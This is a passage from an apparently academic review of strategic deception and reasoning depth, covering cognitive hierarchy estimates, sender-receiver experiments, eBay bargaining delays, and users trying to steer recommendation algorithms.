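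Oey and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which senders generally preferred misleading messages to outright lies, but sent uninformative messages when receivers were suspicious. This resembles the fruit game, where a buyer's bluff misleads a naive seller but only hides the buyer's taste from a sceptical one.

### How many steps people take

Alon and colleagues cite an estimate by Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) that people reason to an average depth of about 1.6 levels. The estimate comes from the cognitive hierarchy model, in which the number of reasoning steps follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 1.6, the model predicts the following shares of players at each level.

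| Steps of reasoning | Approximate level in this reference | Predicted share of players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 32% |
| 2 | 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 4 or more | 3 or higher | 8% |

An average of 1.6 steps therefore corresponds to about level 0.6 on the scale used here, and just under half of players would reach level 1 or higher. The two scales match only loosely, because players who take no steps are usually assumed to choose at random, while the naive fruit buyer pursues its own reward. Players in the cognitive hierarchy also consider a mix of all the shallower types, unlike Alon and colleagues' strictly nested agents.

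Oey and colleagues use the same model and warn that researchers usually adjust the average number of reasoning steps until the model's predictions match people's behaviour. Nobody independently checks whether this average describes how deeply real opponents reason. An average of 1.6 may therefore summarise behaviour well without showing how many steps anyone took.

Ettinger and Jehiel's results suggest that a receiver's mistake need not come from reasoning too few steps. Their trusting receivers may have updated their beliefs quite sensibly after each message, while wrongly assuming that a human sender's honesty never depends on when the message is sent. Two people who reason equally deeply could therefore differ in how easily a patient liar fools them.

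### Evidence from online markets

Platforms find it difficult to measure strategic behaviour in their own data because, as Cen and colleagues explain, a click reflects both what a user thinks of the content and what the user thinks the algorithm will do with the click. If a new algorithm gets more likes than the old one, users may enjoy its choices more, or they may enjoy them less and be clicking to steer it towards something else. Cen and colleagues cite reports of strategic behaviour in online auctions, freelance work and ride-hailing, but their experiment does not measure how common it is in those markets.

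Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, found that eBay bargainers, who have private information and real money at stake, took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. For example, a seller who would accept $80 for a camera can easily refuse $40 but needs more thought to refuse $78. A buyer who gets a slow refusal can infer that the offer was close and raise it slightly.

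A seller could conceal their lowest price by deciding on it in advance and answering every offer after the same delay. The pattern on eBay suggests that many bargainers do not do this, although they have reason to keep their limits private. Cotet and colleagues conclude that people often decide on the spot rather than follow a plan. Their modelling also indicates that more experienced sellers decide more hastily and are more willing to accept offers. These sellers may have learned to hide their hesitation, or they may just know what their goods are worth or want to finish the sale.

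The comments in the music survey are the more direct evidence of people trying to mislead a learning system, but they have other possible explanations. Some participants used private browsing to look things up without affecting their recommendations. A person who wants to keep an embarrassing search secret would do the same, even if no algorithm learned from it. Others kept separate accounts for links from friends, perhaps to keep the system from attributing their friends' tastes to them.

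### Reasoning or routine

Someone who misleads an observer may have worked out what the observer will infer, or may be repeating something that has worked before. People are less able to learn a routine during an experiment if they get little feedback. In the marble game, players saw nothing but the running scores, which were shown after every fifth round. Senders improved by only 0.7 points over 100 rounds, so they must have arrived with most of their skill. They could also adjust to an audience with different beliefs, which suggests that this skill includes some reasoning about others, but does not show how many steps of reasoning they used.

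The buyers in the bargaining game also had no way to find out which suggestions worked. Always suggesting a low price is a familiar haggling habit, so buyers may conceal their valuations this way without much thought. Suggesting a high price for a nearly worthless object is less familiar and makes sense mainly as a way to influence what the seller believes. Luo and colleagues report that the misdirecting buyers had stronger activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex than the other groups did. This shows that the groups differed in more than their suggestions, but people may use the same regions when they apply a complicated rule they already know.

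Practice may have played a larger part in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, where people played the game five times and saw the result of every period. The sample sizes in their tests imply that about 12 of 80 human senders told the truth throughout the first four periods of the first game, and about 27 of 80 did so in the third game. If so, some senders worked out the tactic before they had any experience, but more adopted it after seeing how receivers responded. Those who adopted it later may still have reasoned their way to it, since a sender may need to see a few trusting receivers before realising what to exploit.

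Charness and colleagues' comparison shows that people respond to the incentive to hide their productivity. It does not distinguish workers who foresee a higher target from workers who became more careful after suffering one.

The songs in the music study were random, so participants could not learn during the sessions that clicking "like" brought better songs. But they had years of experience with similar apps. The promise of recommendations led those who used music apps more than once a week to give 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for other participants. The frequent users may have cared more about the recommendations or had stronger habits. To separate these explanations, researchers could describe an algorithm that makes the usual habit backfire, such as one that stops recommending an artist once the listener has liked two of their songs. A listener who plans ahead would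 then stop clicking "like" on their favourite artists, while one who acts out of habit would continue.
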